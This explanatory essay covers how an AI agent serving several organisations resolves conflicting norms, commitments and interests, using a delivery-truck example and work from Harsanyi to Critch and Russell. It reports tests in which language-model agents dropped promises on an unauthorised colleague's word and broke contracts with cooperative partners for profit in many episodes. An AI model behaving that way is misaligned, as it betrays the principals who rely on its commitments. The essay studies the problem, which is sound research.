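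Keeping as many norms as possible can reward an organisation for splitting up its demands. Suppose the consortium tells the truck agent to carry a water tank all day, which means removing the refrigeration unit. The cooperative has issued three separate orders, to deliver milk, cheese and meat. Each conflicts with the water order, so the largest compatible set contains the three food orders, and the agent drops the water. If the cooperative had put all the food in one order, each organisation would have one norm and the sets would be the same size. The agent can prevent this by ranking the organisations first, but the two organisations could not supply that ranking.

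Dropping a norm can also discard more than is needed to resolve the conflict. In an example from *Policy-Adaptable Methods*, Andy must not disclose confidential information to employees of other companies, but must share information about a joint project with a partner company. If he drops the ban, he no longer has to keep any of his employer's secrets, and if he drops the duty to share, he need not tell the partner anything about the project. Narrowing the ban so that he can share project information with the partner would be enough to resolve the conflict.

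The same work combines the two approaches. It gives each norm a colour so that conflicting norms never share one, and uses the colours to find a compatible set of important norms. It then brings back some of the rejected norms in a narrower form. This preserves more of what the organisations asked for, but the result still depends on which norms the designer considers important.

### Composite roles

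Today's agent systems use surprisingly little of the research on norms, according to *Anchoring Distributed Agency*. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) try to bring some of it into a common design for governing AI systems. In their model, an agent has a basic role for each area of activity, such as teaching or parenting. Each role consists of norms, a way to balance the values at stake, and a way to resolve conflicts within that area. An agent active in several areas combines its basic roles into a composite role, which also resolves conflicts between them.

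The norms from each source allow a certain set of actions in a situation *s*. If *AR*₁(*s*) is the set that the first source allows, and so on up to *AR*ₘ(*s*), the agent has a conflict when

*AR*₁(*s*) ∩ *AR*₂(*s*) ∩ … ∩ *AR*ₘ(*s*) = ∅,

which means that no action is acceptable under all the norms together. This definition also covers conflicts among three or more sources that are compatible in pairs. On an ordinary Monday, some of the truck agent's plans may satisfy both organisations, and it can choose the one that best serves its values. On Friday, no plan gives the consortium eight hours and the cooperative six. The agent then has to override norms for that situation until at least one plan is acceptable. Its values help it choose which, and it might, for example, override a norm only if doing so prevents enough harm.

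Because the overrides depend on the situation, the truck agent could put a flood call above the milk without also putting a mileage report above the milk. The model also makes the agent responsible for resolving the conflict, which suits organisations with no common rule-maker. But Sileno and Zurek do not specify how the most difficult step works, in which a function they compare to "practical wisdom" has to combine the values of the different roles. They describe their formal model as a sketch and report no test of it.

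### What the agent owes after breaking a norm

An organisation may still have a claim on the agent after the agent breaks its norm. Logicians use the term contrary-to-duty obligation for a duty that applies when someone fails to fulfil another duty. For example, the cooperative might require its hauliers to deliver on time, and to warn the shops the evening before if they won't.

A duty that arises only when the agent decides to break another can affect which norm it should break. Broersen and colleagues give an example in which Al has to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but cannot do both. If he decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but Al will seem unreliable if he leaves Bob waiting. An agent that compared only the two tasks would overlook this, because the duty to tell Bob does not exist until Al decides against Bob's task. BOID therefore works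 out the full consequences of each option before the agent chooses. Al can do Bob's task, or he can do Chris's task and tell Bob. If he has no way to reach Bob, he breaks two duties by choosing Chris's task.

Before the truck agent accepts the flood call, it should likewise check that it can still warn the shops. The consortium may want to keep its operations confidential, but the agent can tell the shops that the milk will not arrive on Friday without telling them why.

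In the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the authority behind a norm can punish an agent that breaks it, for instance with a fine. The cooperative can therefore still fine the truck agent if it obeys the consortium, unless the cooperative's rules excuse hauliers in an emergency.

An agent that resolves a conflict by dropping or narrowing a norm can easily lose track of these duties. If it deletes the delivery norm, it will find no breach and so no reason to warn the shops. When the organisations are independent, the agent should keep the original norm, record the breach, and carry out the duties that follow. A member can pay the fine itself and try to make up for the missed delivery. A delegate should make sure that the principal it let down doesn't bear any fine, and should tell that principal early enough to find another truck.

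## When should the agent renegotiate, withdraw or refuse to join?

The truck agent does not have to break a norm if one of its organisations will change its terms. If neither will, one of its agreements may allow it to withdraw. It could also have avoided the conflict by refusing to join one of the organisations, but an agent that refuses every membership that might cause a conflict will be of little use.

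### Three changes to a contract

Suppose again that the consortium orders the truck agent to drive to a flooded town at night, and the cooperative forbids its hauliers to drive after dark. Kollingbaum and colleagues, who designed the NoA agents, describe three changes that would free an agent in this position:

| Change | Example | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the prohibition | The ban on night driving covers only hill roads | Cooperative |
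| Widen the obligation | The truck may arrive at any time before noon tomorrow | Consortium |
| Add a permission that overrides the prohibition | The truck may drive tonight despite the ban | Cooperative |

Widening an obligation makes it easier to fulfil, because more actions then count as fulfilling it. Each change affects only one contract, so the agent needs consent only from the organisation whose norm changes. In the research agent's case, the free service could accept a summary instead of the full data, so the company would not have to change its norm.

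The agent can start with the organisation that would lose less. If a morning delivery would reach the town in time, the consortium gives up nothing by accepting one. If not, the agent should ask the cooperative for permission for one night, which is a smaller request than a permanent change to the ban. If it asks both and both agree, it should tell one that it no longer needs the concession.

The agent should also consider how much a concession covers. Permission to use the valley road tonight gives it only one lawful route, which would be unusable if the valley flooded. Permission to use any route would make the obligation strongly consistent, in NoA's terms, instead of weakly consistent. Kollingbaum and colleagues show which changes would help but do not model the bargaining, so the agent needs another way to decide what to offer in return.

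### Who can release the agent from a promise

When the agent has made a promise to a particular person, it also has to know who can cancel the promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the person who received the promise the creditor. Only the creditor, someone the creditor has named to decide, or someone authorised by the operator's policy can release the agent, and rank alone is not enough. If the truck agent has promised a shop manager milk by noon, the cooperative's booking clerk cannot cancel that promise unless the manager or the cooperative's rules authorise him to.

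Wei and colleagues tested six language models as assistants in simulated workplace chats. In a typical case, the assistant promised a colleague that it would book a room once the agenda was final, and someone later told it not to. With no policy about cancellations, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs after a direct cancellation by a colleague who had no right to cancel, compared with 17 per cent when nobody had tried to cancel. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, tended to make the opposite mistake, carrying out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the colleague who had been promised the booking cancelled it.

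A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a commitment raised gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. The policy helped Qwen3.5-9B little, because it usually acknowledged the cancellation but lost track of it a few turns later. When the models kept a ledger of their own commitments, four out of five stopped making this mistake. An agent therefore needs both a rule about who can release it from a commitment and a record of whether it has been released.

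### Dropping a shared goal

Other agents may be working towards the same goal and relying on the agent to do its part. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers, A and B, who travel in convoy until B knows his way home. If each intends only to do his part, B may recognise a road and pull over to enjoy the scenery, leaving A to wonder whether B's car has broken down.

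In the theory of joint intentions, which extends earlier work by Cohen and Levesque, two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it and that both want to. (Mutual belief means that both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on.) The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. An agent that privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible can stop working on it, but must then make this known to its partner.

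This list does not include a more important job elsewhere, so the truck agent could not abandon a delivery round it shares with the cooperative's loading crew just because the flood call matters more. Accepting the flood call and then declaring the round impossible would also be cheating. Levesque and colleagues remark, in a note on individual goals, that it would be better to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority. In the meantime, the agents can write the exception into their reason for cooperating. If the truck and the crew commit to Friday's round on the assumption that there is no flood alarm, an alarm ends the commitment once both know about it.

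In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings distinguishes a commitment from its conventions, the rules that set out when an agent should reconsider it and what the agent should do then. In one of his examples, for agents that cannot send many messages, an agent that drops a commitment tells everyone whose work depends on it, and tells those who would merely have benefited if it has messages to spare. The truck agent would first warn the shops that have no other supplier, and then perhaps a haulier who had hoped to share a load. For joint commitments, Jennings also requires members to tell the whole team if their commitment changes, and the others must then check whether the joint effort can still succeed.

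Jennings also designed a convention called joint responsibility, in which agents commit to a plan as well as a goal. If the plan fails, they look for another plan with the same team, then for one with a different team, and give up the goal only if they find neither. Jennings explains in *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* that he developed this model after agents in two industrial applications had trouble cooperating when anything unexpected happened. Under this convention, the truck agent would look for another haulier before it cancelled the food round.

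An agent can also reconsider too often. Jennings cites experiments from 1991 in which Kinny and Georgeff compared agents in environments that changed at different speeds. Bold agents, which never reconsidered their plans, did best, and cautious agents, which reconsidered readily, did worst. But Jennings says a good convention matters much more when conditions change fast, as they do in a flood.

He also points out that agents cannot reach mutual belief if messages may get lost. The truck agent might settle for an acknowledgement from each shop, and telephone the ones that do not reply.

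### Paying to withdraw

Renegotiation fails if the other side refuses or does not answer in time. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose contracts that either party can leave without the other's consent. The contract sets a price for the work and a penalty for each party, which that party pays to the other if it withdraws. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice, and a party with no penalty is barely committed.

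Such a contract can make a deal possible where a binding one cannot. Suppose the cooperative wants to book the truck for a small job next month. By then, another haulier may offer to do the job for anything from 0 to 100 euros, and another customer may offer the truck agent anything from 0 to 110 euros for the same hours. Every amount within each range is equally likely. Without a contract, the cooperative expects to pay 50 euros and the agent expects to earn 55. No binding price can therefore be low enough for the cooperative and high enough for the agent.

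The figures come from an example by Sandholm and Lesser, whose solution has a price of 52.5, a penalty of 30 for the buyer (here the cooperative) and a penalty of 20 for the seller (the truck agent). The seller has to announce first whether it is withdrawing. The cooperative can now expect to pay about 45.8 euros and the agent to earn about 61.7, so both do better than without a contract.

The table shows what happens if the agent withdraws in three situations. If both sides keep the contract, the agent always earns 52.5 and the cooperative always pays 52.5.

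| Agent's other offer | Cooperative's other offer | Agent earns after withdrawing | Cooperative pays after withdrawal | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 90 | 95 | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | +20 |

In the top row, the truck goes to a customer who values it at 100 euros, and another haulier does the cooperative's job for 60. The agent pays the cooperative a penalty of 20, which doesn't change their combined gain. Both are better off than under the original contract, and together they gain 40 euros.

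Withdrawal can also do harm. In the middle row, the agent gains 17.5 euros by withdrawing, but the cooperative loses 22.5 euros even after it receives the penalty. A higher penalty would have prevented this withdrawal, but also some useful ones.

### Waiting for the other side to withdraw

In the bottom row, both sides would gain if the agent withdrew, but a strategic agent will not. An agent that ignored the cooperative's next move would withdraw whenever its other offer exceeded 72.5, the price plus its own penalty. A strategic agent waits because there is a 22.5 per cent chance that another haulier will charge less than 22.5, in which case the cooperative will withdraw. The agent could then take its other offer without paying a penalty, and would also receive 30 euros.

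With an offer of 80, the agent can withdraw and keep 60. If it waits, it can expect

0.225 × (80 + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5 ≈ 65.4,

so it waits. By the same reasoning, it should withdraw only for offers above about 87.0. In the bottom row, the cooperative's other haulier charges 60, so the cooperative does not withdraw either. Both sides remain in a contract that costs them 20 euros in total.

The two sides together gain an average of about 15.9 euros with this contract, taken over all possible offers. If the agent withdrew at every offer above 72.5, they would gain about 17.8 euros, so waiting costs them about 1.9 euros. Without a contract they would gain only 5 euros, so this one is still well worth signing.

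Sandholm and Lesser also consider contracts in which both sides announce their decisions simultaneously. With the same price and penalties, the agent is less reluctant to withdraw under these contracts than when it has to announce first. Sandholm and Lesser still see advantages in taking turns, partly because the side that goes second has no reason to wait.

These calculations suit a member, because a member may reasonably look after its own income. A delegate that serves both the cooperative and the other customer has no reason to hold out for a penalty. It can ask the cooperative what another haulier would charge, and move the truck if doing so leaves neither principal worse off.

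Preset penalties also have legal limits. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) points out that penalty clauses may not cover everything that happens, and that a party may use legal doctrines to avoid a penalty. For example, a contract might penalise cancelling a delivery but not delivering spoiled milk. A penalty also doesn't determine how the agent's other partners will react, which arbitration functions address.

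Making withdrawal too cheap also discourages others from relying on the agent. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes agents' reluctance to depend on future cooperation when the benefits depend on what others do. A shop will hesitate to order a week's milk if the truck agent can cancel on Thursday night for 20 euros. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise over time, so the truck agent could withdraw cheaply a month ahead but not the evening before.

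### MPAC and escalation

If the organisations have their own agents, those agents may be able to settle a clash before the truck agent has to choose. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that answer to different principals and share something, such as a set of files or a travel budget, when nobody has authority over all of them.

Before acting, each agent announces what it intends to do, which resources it will affect, its priority, and how long the announcement is valid. A program called the coordinator compares the announcements. If two overlap, it sends a conflict report to the agents involved, and they can accept or dispute it. Participants with the role of owner or arbiter can settle the conflict. If they don't, an agent can escalate it to a designated arbiter, and the original owners can then no longer decide it.

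If nobody settles the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resource, blocking new changes to it. This is sensible for a file that two agents want to edit, but freezing a truck would stop it from delivering either water or milk. For urgent work, the organisations would need an arbiter who can answer quickly, or a default that applies if no answer comes in time.

Qian and colleagues tried the protocol in seven demonstrations with Claude models. In one, a security agent and a code-quality agent planned to change the same two files, and each independently proposed putting the security fix first. In another, agents for a father, a mother and a child disagreed over where to stay, and compromised on a boutique hotel for one night and camping for the next.

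In another test, three agents reviewed related pieces of code. The review took 131.76 seconds when the agents worked one after another with a person mediating, and 27.38 seconds with MPAC. Time lost to waiting and rework fell from 68.65 seconds to 3.02, while the time the models spent on their decisions fell only from 63.11 to 57.13.

This was a single run, and Qian and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The agents worked in parallel only when they used MPAC, so parallel work alone would probably have produced part of the improvement. The benchmark had no parallel run without MPAC to separate the two effects. It also measured speed, which doesn't show whether the agents settled their conflicts fairly.

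MPAC coordinates agents that each represent their own principal, but it does not resolve conflicting loyalties within one agent. If the consortium and the cooperative each had a booking agent, MPAC could detect that both had claimed the same truck hours and refer the dispute to an arbiter they had both accepted. The truck agent would only have to carry out the decision. But if the truck agent itself represents both organisations, the protocol lets it report the clash but gives it no way to decide whose interests should come first.

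### Leaving an organisation

Withdrawing from Friday's job is a smaller step than leaving the cooperative, and one clash is seldom a good reason to leave. Leaving makes more sense when the same clash keeps returning and neither organisation will change the terms that cause it. The agent should then leave at a quiet time. If a carrier leaves the consortium in the dry season, for example, the consortium has months to find another.

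A departing agent also has to deal with unfinished work. In MPAC, it can declare whether it is withdrawing its announced plans, transferring them or letting them expire. The truck agent could do the same with its bookings, as long as the new haulier has agreed to take them and the shops know whom to expect.

### Deciding whether to join

Many of these problems are easier to solve before the agent joins, when it has made no promises and nobody is relying on it. It should ask at least four questions:

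- Does it have the abilities, time and equipment that the role requires?
- Can it fulfil the new obligations without breaking its existing ones, and do both organisations allow it to hold the two roles together?
- Which events would excuse it, and who decides whether they have happened?
- Who can release it from a promise, and what will it owe if it withdraws?

Language-model agents often need to ask whether they are able to do what they promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that depend on abilities an agent does not have. For instance, an agent that cannot act after a conversation ends should not promise to send a reminder tomorrow. According to Jennings, a promise to act also commits the resources that the action needs, so the truck agent should treat the hours it has already promised as unavailable, even if the truck is still in the depot.

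Recent tests suggest that language models are also poor at preparing for events that might excuse them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several simulated weeks. Prices varied, food spoiled and some deliveries went missing. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The models left out clauses for unexpected events unless a prompt told them to include some.

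Such clauses work best for a few events that everyone can observe. Sandholm and Lesser explain that the possible combinations of events soon become unmanageable, and that a party may lie about an event that only it can see. The truck agent could therefore ask for a clause that excuses it during an official flood alarm, which is public, and a withdrawal penalty for problems only it can see, such as a weak battery.

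Careful terms will not help if the agent is willing to break them for profit. The models that Sajja and colleagues tested broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, even when the contracts were easy to keep. Instructions or incentives to comply reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, although the models then earned significantly less. A prospective partner would want to know how an agent behaves when breaking a contract is profitable, as well as whether it has enough time for the work.

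For an agent that does intend to keep its word, refusal is better than a later breach if a breach is likely enough and harmful enough. Let *B* be the benefit if the agent joins and keeps its promise, and *L* the loss if it joins and breaks it, both compared with refusing at the start. If *q* is the probability that it will have to break the promise, joining is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qL*, or

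*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose a season with the consortium is worth 500 euros if the agent keeps its promise, and a missed flood call costs 2,000 euros because the consortium has turned other carriers away. The agent should join only if the chance of missing a call is below 20 per cent. If it agrees to give enough notice for the consortium to find a replacement, the loss might fall to 500 euros, and joining would be worthwhile if the chance were below 50 per cent. A member can include its own gains and losses, but a delegate should count only those of its principals.

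If the chance of missing a call is 10 per cent, the same calculation gives an expected benefit of 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 250 euros, which the agent gives up if it refuses to take any risk. If every carrier were as cautious, the consortium would have no trucks. The agent can often avoid both extremes by offering to take on part of the role, such as flood duty from Monday to Thursday, when the cooperative has no chilled food to deliver.

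## What weights should the agent give to the organisations' interests?

Suppose neither organisation will change its terms and the truck agent is a delegate of both. The agent cannot base its choice on what the work is worth to itself, so it has to decide how large a loss for one principal is acceptable in exchange for a gain for the other.

The agent can start by rejecting any plan that could be improved for one principal without making it worse for another. The plans that remain are called Pareto-optimal. Because the agent cannot be sure what will happen, it chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. Each principal judges a policy by its expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

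This requirement still leaves a very wide choice. Critch points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) that even a policy of serving one principal and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that an agent in this position should maximise a weighted sum of its principals' utilities. His theorem has four assumptions:

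- Each principal ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- The agent also ranks them by the expected value of some utility function.
- They all use the same probabilities.
- If every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.

It follows that the agent's utility function, apart from a constant, has the form

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the principals' utilities and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed weights. If the agent must also prefer whatever all its principals prefer, the weights need not be negative.

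Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later proofs fix it. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) also proves that an agent that almost respects its principals' shared preferences still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

If an agent can randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' utilities. To see why, suppose the agent can serve only the consortium, which gives the consortium a utility of 10 and the cooperative 0, serve only the cooperative, which reverses those utilities, or compromise, which gives each 4. If the weights add up to one, the compromise always scores 4 and serving the principal with the larger weight scores at least 5, so no weights would lead the agent to compromise. But the compromise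 is not Pareto-optimal, because the agent could give each principal an expected utility of 5 by tossing a coin to decide which one to serve.

The theorem also makes a strong assumption about the principals, that they care only about expected utility. But in the example, a cooperative that lost the toss on Friday morning might well wish it had taken the 4.

### Finding a common scale

The theorem determines neither the weights nor a common scale for the principals' utilities. Multiplying every number in a principal's utility function by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If the consortium scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and the cooperative scores them from 0 to 10, equal weights strongly favour the consortium.

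One remedy is to rescale each principal's utilities to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, then add them up. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) mentions a result by Brandl that leads to a sum of this kind. But rescaling gives every principal's gap between best and worst the same weight, even if one principal could lose a crate of yoghurt and the other could lose a town's drinking water. A principal's scale also changes whenever someone thinks of an outcome worse than its current worst. And like any method that uses reported utilities, rescaling gives principals a reason to misreport them.

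A sum of utilities need not be a sum of well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses this problem, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. The objection is less serious for a delegate whose job is to satisfy its principals' preferences. It matters more if the agent is also supposed to care about the people in the flooded town, because the consortium's utility function may not represent their needs well.

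### Three rules compared

Suppose the principals have agreed on a scale, on which 0 is what each would have without the truck. The agent has three plans for Friday, with these invented values:

| Plan | Consortium | Cooperative | Sum | Product | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank: water by tank, dry goods to one shop | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Central shop: two loads of bottled water, all food to one shop | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2,400 | 40 |
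| Every shop: one load of bottled water, food to every shop | 45 | 50 | 95 | 2,250 | 45 |

An agent that maximises the equally weighted sum chooses the tank plan, which gives the consortium 40 more and the cooperative 30 less than the central-shop plan. By this rule, the tank plan is better however little the cooperative has left. The rule makes sense only if the two principals' gains and losses are comparable.

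The Nash product multiplies the principals' gains and favours the central-shop plan. A plan that gives one side no gain has a product of zero. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) explains that this keeps any party from ending up with nothing. The baseline for measuring gains could be what each principal would have without an agreement, though *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of games for testing AI models, uses each player's lowest payoff.

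The baseline can change the result. If the cooperative could get 20 by hiring another haulier, the tank plan would leave it worse off than no agreement. Its gain would be 20 from the central-shop plan and 30 from the every-shop plan, so the products would be 1,200 and 1,350, and the agent would visit every shop. The Nash product therefore favours principals with good alternatives. That is realistic in bargaining but hard to defend as fair, because the flooded town has no other truck to call.

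Under a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the agent helps the worst-off by comparing the lower value in each plan and choosing the plan where that value is highest, which is the every-shop plan. The agent must be able to tell which principal is worse off, but it doesn't consider how much the better-off one could gain, so it would still visit every shop if the tank plan were worth 1,000 to the consortium.

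The rules also respond differently to a change of scale. If the cooperative doubled all its numbers, the sum would favour the every-shop plan, and helping the worst-off would favour the central-shop plan. The Nash product would still favour the central-shop plan, because doubling one principal's gains doubles every plan's product. If the principals can agree on a baseline but not on a common scale, the Nash product is the only one of these rules the agent can use.

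The Nash product is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem. The central-shop plan also has the highest weighted sum if the consortium's weight is between 0.4 and about 0.43 and the cooperative has the rest. Choosing the Nash product is therefore an indirect way of choosing weights. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch recalled that many ways of combining preferences had seemed different to him until they turned out to be weighted sums.

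In practice, the rules may disagree less often than in this table. *GT-HarmBench* reports results mainly for the sum because the three rules largely agree in its games. One exception is Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. The sum often ranks mutual cooperation equal to only one player giving way, while the other two rules favour mutual cooperation alone.

When the rules do disagree, choosing one is a value judgement. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) makes this point about such formulas in general. A delegate should leave the choice to its principals, who can make it when they set up the agent, before either knows whose emergency will come first.

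### When the principals hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities is strong. The consortium may expect far more floods than the cooperative does, and neither may be willing to change its mind. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights can then leave both organisations worse off by their own estimates.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half, and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

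If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob expects the same, so both prefer this bet to an equal split.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises *r* times Alice's utility plus (1 − *r*) times Bob's. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*).

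| Alice's weight *r* | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the cake's colour. But Alice would never get more than half the cake, so she could expect at most 20. Bob faces the same limit at 2/3, where the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so no fixed weight lets both of them expect 27.

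Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to shift its weights as it learns. If *o* is everything it has observed so far, it should choose the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁P₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ | *o*, *a*].

Here P₁(*o*) is the probability principal 1 assigned to those observations, given what the agent had done, and E₁[*U*₁ | *o*, *a*] is the utility principal 1 would now expect from the action. The agent therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the agent saw.

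If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1. Alice's share is then 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. If each had been only 60 per cent sure of their colour, her share would have risen only to 0.6, and the robot would have split the cake. Both would have preferred the split too, because a bet would have given each an expected 18 instead of 20.

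Small differences in belief add up over time. Suppose the consortium thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a flood alarm on any day, the cooperative thinks the chance is 10 per cent, and both start with a weight of 0.5. The consortium's weight rises to about 0.81 if there are two alarms in the next five days and falls to about 0.22 if there are none. A consortium that overestimated the risk of floods would therefore have less claim on the truck when a flood finally came.

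### The idea behind the proof

Critch and Russell first consider the principals before the agent has seen anything. Each principal uses its own beliefs to work out the expected utility of every policy. Because the agent can randomise between policies, the argument about coin tosses applies again, and a Pareto-optimal policy maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂] for some weights, which are still fixed at this stage. If one weight is zero, the agent also has to avoid needless harm to that principal.

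They then combine the two principals' views into a single decision problem that starts with a hidden coin toss. With probability *w*₁, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts. With probability *w*₂, the same holds for principal 2. A policy's expected utility in this combined problem is the weighted sum above, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the ones an ordinary agent would choose if it faced only the combined problem.

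An ordinary agent would learn about the hidden coin from what it observed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose principal 1 becomes proportional to *w*₁P₁(*o*), which is the shifted weight in the theorem. If both principals have the same beliefs, P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are always equal, so the weights stay in the same ratio and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

The coin is only a mathematical device. The accuracy of the cooperative's flood forecasts doesn't actually affect how much its milk matters, but the agent behaves as if it did because both principals expected to benefit from that arrangement when they agreed to it.

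Weights can also shift because principals discount the future at different rates, regardless of their beliefs. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives a method for an AI agent to maximise the sum of such principals' discounted payoffs. Suppose the cooperative values a benefit next week at 90 per cent of the same benefit today, and the consortium values it at 50 per cent. If both have equal weight at the start, a benefit four weeks away counts about ten times as much if it goes to the cooperative. An agent that follows the original plan will therefore increasingly favour the cooperative, which is the more patient principal.

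### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Alice and Bob both want to bet against each other, but only because each expects the other to lose. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this kind of agreement has no moral force. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. An international organisation is willing to build the bridge if the people agree, but Mongin says it should not treat their agreement as a reason to do so. It would need some other reason, though he does not conclude that the bridge would be bad.

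Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 per cent, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so both want to fight. If they agreed that the chances were even, each would expect −2.

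The cake bet has the same weakness. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while splitting the cake produces 40. If the utilities are comparable, an agent that used any single set of beliefs and equal weights would split the cake.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that an agent be required to respect unanimous indifference only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the agent's utility function is then a linear combination of its principals' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its beliefs are a linear combination of their beliefs. The truck agent could keep its weights fixed and, for example, set the daily chance of an alarm at 20 per cent, halfway between its principals' estimates.

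This proposal avoids an earlier impossibility result, which showed that an agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function cannot respect every unanimous preference unless it effectively copies one person's beliefs or utilities. Critch and Russell's agent avoids it differently, by never settling on one set of beliefs for all its principals. Allowing people to be unsure of their probabilities does not remove the difficulty. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that if the beliefs they find most plausible do not overlap, a planner who respects every unanimous preference must rely on one person's preferences alone. Even a shared range of beliefs is not enough to prevent spurious unanimity, according to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), because people can reach the same conclusion from different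 points in the range.

Averaging beliefs can also go wrong when the principals have private information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Both then say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball and assumed that the other drew a black one, so an observer who knows the setup can infer that they drew two white balls, an even number. Averaging their opinions would still give "odd". The truck agent should therefore ask its principals why they expect floods, and share their reasons if they allow it, before it averages their beliefs.

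### Telling a bet from a useful trade

Some agreements between people with different beliefs are not bets. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for these. If everyone prefers a change, it passes the test when there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it.

In their start-up example, the founder puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but does not want to risk her own million dollars. An investor who puts it at 30 per cent is willing to supply the money for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared either estimate, so it passes. The cake bet fails because no single estimate would make both Alice and Bob want it. Alice prefers it to an equal split only if the chance of a red cake is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

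A delegate can use this test without knowing its principals' actual beliefs, as long as it knows their utilities. Suppose the consortium and the cooperative now use the truck on alternate days, and the delegate considers giving it to the consortium on days with a flood alarm and to the cooperative on all other days. Both may prefer this whether the chance of an alarm is 10 or 30 per cent, because the consortium has little use for the truck in dry weather, so the change would pass the test. Giving the cooperative extra hours in August because the consortium's forecast for July was wrong would be much harder to justify.

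However, the test only shows whether the principals' agreement is a good reason for a change, so the agent still needs weights or another rule to choose among the arrangements that pass.

### Will the loser keep the agreement?

Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach depends on the principals' willingness to uphold a contract after its hidden bets are settled. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examined this in a small simulation. An agent crosses a grid that represents a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five slips.

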